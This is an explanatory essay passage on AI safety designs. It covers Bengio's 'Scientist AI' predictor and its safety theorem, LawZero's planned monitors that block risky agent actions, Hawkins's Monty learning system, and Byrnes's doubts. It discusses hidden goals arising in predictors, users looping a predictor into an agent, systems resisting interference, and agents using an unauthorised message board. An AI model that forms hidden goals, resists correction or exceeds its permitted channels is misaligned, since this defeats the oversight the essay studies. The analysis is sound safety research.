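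Scientist AI can help people choose which tests to run on the glue. If it gives a 50 percent chance that the glue fails at 500 degrees, it will learn more from a test there than from one at a temperature where it is already almost certain of the result. It can calculate how informative each possible test would be, and people can run the most informative one. This answers much of Gwern's point about learning, but not his point about time, since people still have to run the tests.

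### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor could acquire a goal by accident if its makers scored it on what happened after it made a prediction. A traffic forecaster scored on its published forecasts might score higher by publishing forecasts that make drivers behave more predictably. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rule this out by training on a fixed set of data, so a prediction's effects on the world cannot raise or lower the system's score.

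Under this condition, engineers may not test several versions on the public and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best. Presumably they also may not keep the version that customers liked most, which is how companies normally improve a product. Later events may be included in the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

Bengio and colleagues then consider whether training could produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Their theorem limits the probability to the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective about equally well. The second is how much training could raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. (These figures are invented.)

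They expect the share to be tiny because the disasters they have in mind require many errors that fit together. If a disaster requires a predictor to miss five warning signs, and the predictor has an independent 0.01 probability of missing each, it will miss all five once in ten billion times. But a single flaw could make it miss all five, just as one motive could produce both of the unlikely conditions in Hawkins's case against an unstoppable machine. The second number in the theorem allows for flaws that training favours. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for thinking this number is small, mainly that training contains no signal that points towards harm, but they have not measured it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, and promises experiments to test them.

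### Forecasts that come true because somebody made them

A bank asks a widely trusted predictor how likely it is that customers will rush to withdraw their money this week. If the predictor publishes 5 percent, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5 percent. If it publishes 90 percent, they panic and the chance really is 90 percent. Either forecast would be accurate, so aiming for accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor publishes.

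Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has a single answer, but only for a world where the forecast stays secret, and the bank may need to know what happens once it is public. In the 2026 version, separate code that people write and can inspect chooses among the accurate forecasts by stated rules.

Somebody therefore has to write down that a calm bank is better than a panic. This is much easier to write than what Byrnes wanted for his Judge, and a goal people can read is better than one hidden in a neural network. But the system as a whole now has a preference, even if the predictor does not.

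Other weaknesses come from limited computing power. The system is guaranteed to approach the right probabilities only as computing power grows without limit. A real system may never find the best theory, and Bengio and colleagues compare its search to that of a nearly blind person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They propose giving it every theory that human scientists have already thought of. If it still misses the theory under which a drug is dangerous, it will report a low risk, an honest mistake that the safety theorem does not cover.

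They have not finished the step that separates claims from facts either. The 2026 paper sets out what that step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. A neural network could also hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, and these would not appear in its explanations.

The easiest way to get round Scientist AI's design is for a user to ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. After a few rounds, the user and the system together make up an agent. Bengio and colleagues want a second copy of the system to block answers likely to lead to harm, but they say technical measures alone cannot prevent misuse.

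### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, by November 2026 it had published its safety case but had not shown a working product, and it planned to demonstrate its first products in 2027. These will initially monitor other companies' agents, such as those based on Claude and Gemini, and block any action whose estimated chance of harm is too high.

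This is a sensible first use, because a guard that only flags actions as too risky doesn't need goals of its own. But in their 2025 proposal, Bengio and his colleagues required the guard to be at least as capable as the system it guards. LawZero would therefore have to keep pace with the leading companies, which have far more money. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio in April 2026, reported that critics doubted the approach was technically workable and worried that it would come too late to matter.

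Bengio told 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, that building honesty into AI would also make it safe. He said he had extended the design and now believed his team could turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July paper does not cover the safety of such agents, but LawZero says it is working on them. The best-known project to build intelligence without agency was planning to add some agency before it had released a product.

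### How Monty learns a mug

Hawkins's own project instead built software that learns by moving and sensing. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes this software, which is called Monty after Vernon Mountcastle. Most of its tests take place in a simulated space containing one object. Monty's camera is zoomed in ten times, so it captures only a small patch of the object at a time. A second camera with a wider view helps find the object at the start but is not used for learning.

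Monty learns a mug much as a cortical column does in Hawkins's theory, with a camera patch in place of a fingertip and a learning module in place of the column. A sensor module turns each patch into a feature, such as a curved surface, with a location and an orientation. When Monty senses an unknown object, the learning module compares the features and the movements between them with all its stored models. Multiple learning modules vote on positions as well as objects, so one that has detected a rim and another that has detected a handle can agree on a mug only if the rim and handle are the right distance apart.

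*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that voting and well-chosen movements let Monty recognise objects quickly. When Monty learns, it changes only the part of a model that corresponds to where it is sensing, which should protect what it already knows. The paper also reports that Monty compares well with deep learning on the amount of computation it needs, and that it needs considerably less when it explores an object efficiently. These results are promising for a small system, but recognising objects is a long way from doing science, and the study did not test learning without labels, which Monty's designers consider central.

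### Goals inside the learning modules

Monty moves its camera in two ways. Simple routines slide it smoothly over a surface or towards something prominent, without using any knowledge of objects. The learning modules can also propose a target for the system to reach, which Clay and colleagues call a goal state. Suppose a module has narrowed the object down to a mug or a drinking glass. Its models of the two differ where the mug would have a handle, so it proposes moving the camera there. The motor system, which has no model of mugs, computes the movement.

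A goal state of this kind is an instrumental goal because it helps Monty identify the object, which is the task the programmers gave it. They also programmed it to stop when it has recognised the object or run out of steps. Monty compares camera positions, none of which involves an off switch, so it has no reason to resist being turned off.

None of this contradicts Hawkins's 2021 claim that a machine has goals only if people design them in. It fits less well with his comparison of the neocortex to a map. A map doesn't suggest where to look next, but every learning module in Monty can, and these modules are modelled on the neocortex. Hawkins had assigned goals to a stand-in for the old brain. In Monty, that stand-in mostly carries out goals that the learning modules propose, although the purpose behind them still comes from outside.

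The distinction will matter more as Monty improves. Clay and colleagues want future versions to press buttons, move objects around a table, plan long-term actions and model people's minds. A high-level module would break a goal into simpler ones for the modules below it. If somebody gave such a system the job of building a Mars habitat, it could find the reasons to resist interference that Byrnes described, using the same process that worked out where to look for a handle. Whether it acted on them would depend on what else its designers had told it to value.

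Clay and colleagues call Monty "a sensorimotor agent". By Bengio's test it has a little of all three ingredients, since it can learn, it can move a camera, and it prefers informative views. His safety argument doesn't apply to Monty, because the argument depends on a fixed set of data and Monty's movements determine what data it gets. This is harmless while Monty only moves a camera, but Scientist AI is still considerably closer to the machine that Hawkins called safe in 2004.

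### Byrnes's doubts about thinking without reward

Around 2019 Byrnes spent a month or two enthusiastic about almost exactly that machine, a neocortex that learns by prediction and gets no reward. By 2021 he was less enthusiastic, partly because he thought it was less safe than he had hoped. He also doubted it could be clever enough to help with the hardest problems, such as making more powerful AI safe.

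He pictures the neocortex as many small models competing for influence. A model gains influence when its predictions come true, as in science, and when it leads to reward, as in a market. Without competition for reward, the system has no way to choose what to think about next, and it won't learn how to work on a question for a week.

Scientist AI has a partial answer. Its Explainer component proposes intermediate statements that might help with a question, such as a sketch of a proof, and the predictor judges how likely each statement is to be true. Training can favour short explanations that make the final answer more certain, which lets the system distinguish a useful sketch from one that is correct in every line but doesn't help answer the question.

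But that is a reward signal. To generate theories and explanations, Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to produce each candidate in proportion to its reward. If one proof sketch scores 3 and another scores 1, the network should produce the first three times as often, whereas a system that maximised reward would produce only the first. The reward depends on how well a candidate explains fixed data or answers a question, and never on what happens in the world. So Byrnes seems to be right that hard thinking needs some measure of value, and Bengio may be right that this measure needn't give a machine goals outside its own calculations.

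Nobody has shown that this is enough for serious research. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading ones. Research also involves decisions that are hard to score by how much they increase certainty about one question, such as whether to drop that question after three months for a better one. People could make those decisions, but then progress would depend on how fast people work. If the system learned to make them, it would develop habits of long-range planning, which is where one would look for a hidden agent.

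### Selling predictions to people who want the work done

Byrnes also had a more practical doubt. He thought people would want their robots, and that nobody could persuade the world to stop at tools without very solid proof that agents would cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues also expect strong pressure towards agents, because companies compete for profit and countries for military advantage, and both kinds of competition favour systems that act on their own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that making agents is good business because users want them.

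Someone who asks which flight to take usually wants a ticket, and a company that asks why its software keeps crashing wants the fault repaired. A predictor can give both excellent advice and still leave them with most of the work. A competitor can then write a short program that lets a similar predictor carry out its own advice, and charge more.

By 2026 companies were running many agents. The roughly 1,200 that used the unauthorised message board that July all came from one OpenAI test. LawZero had no predictor on the market, but its plan to start with a guard for other companies' agents at least suits this market, because customers can buy the guard and keep their agents.
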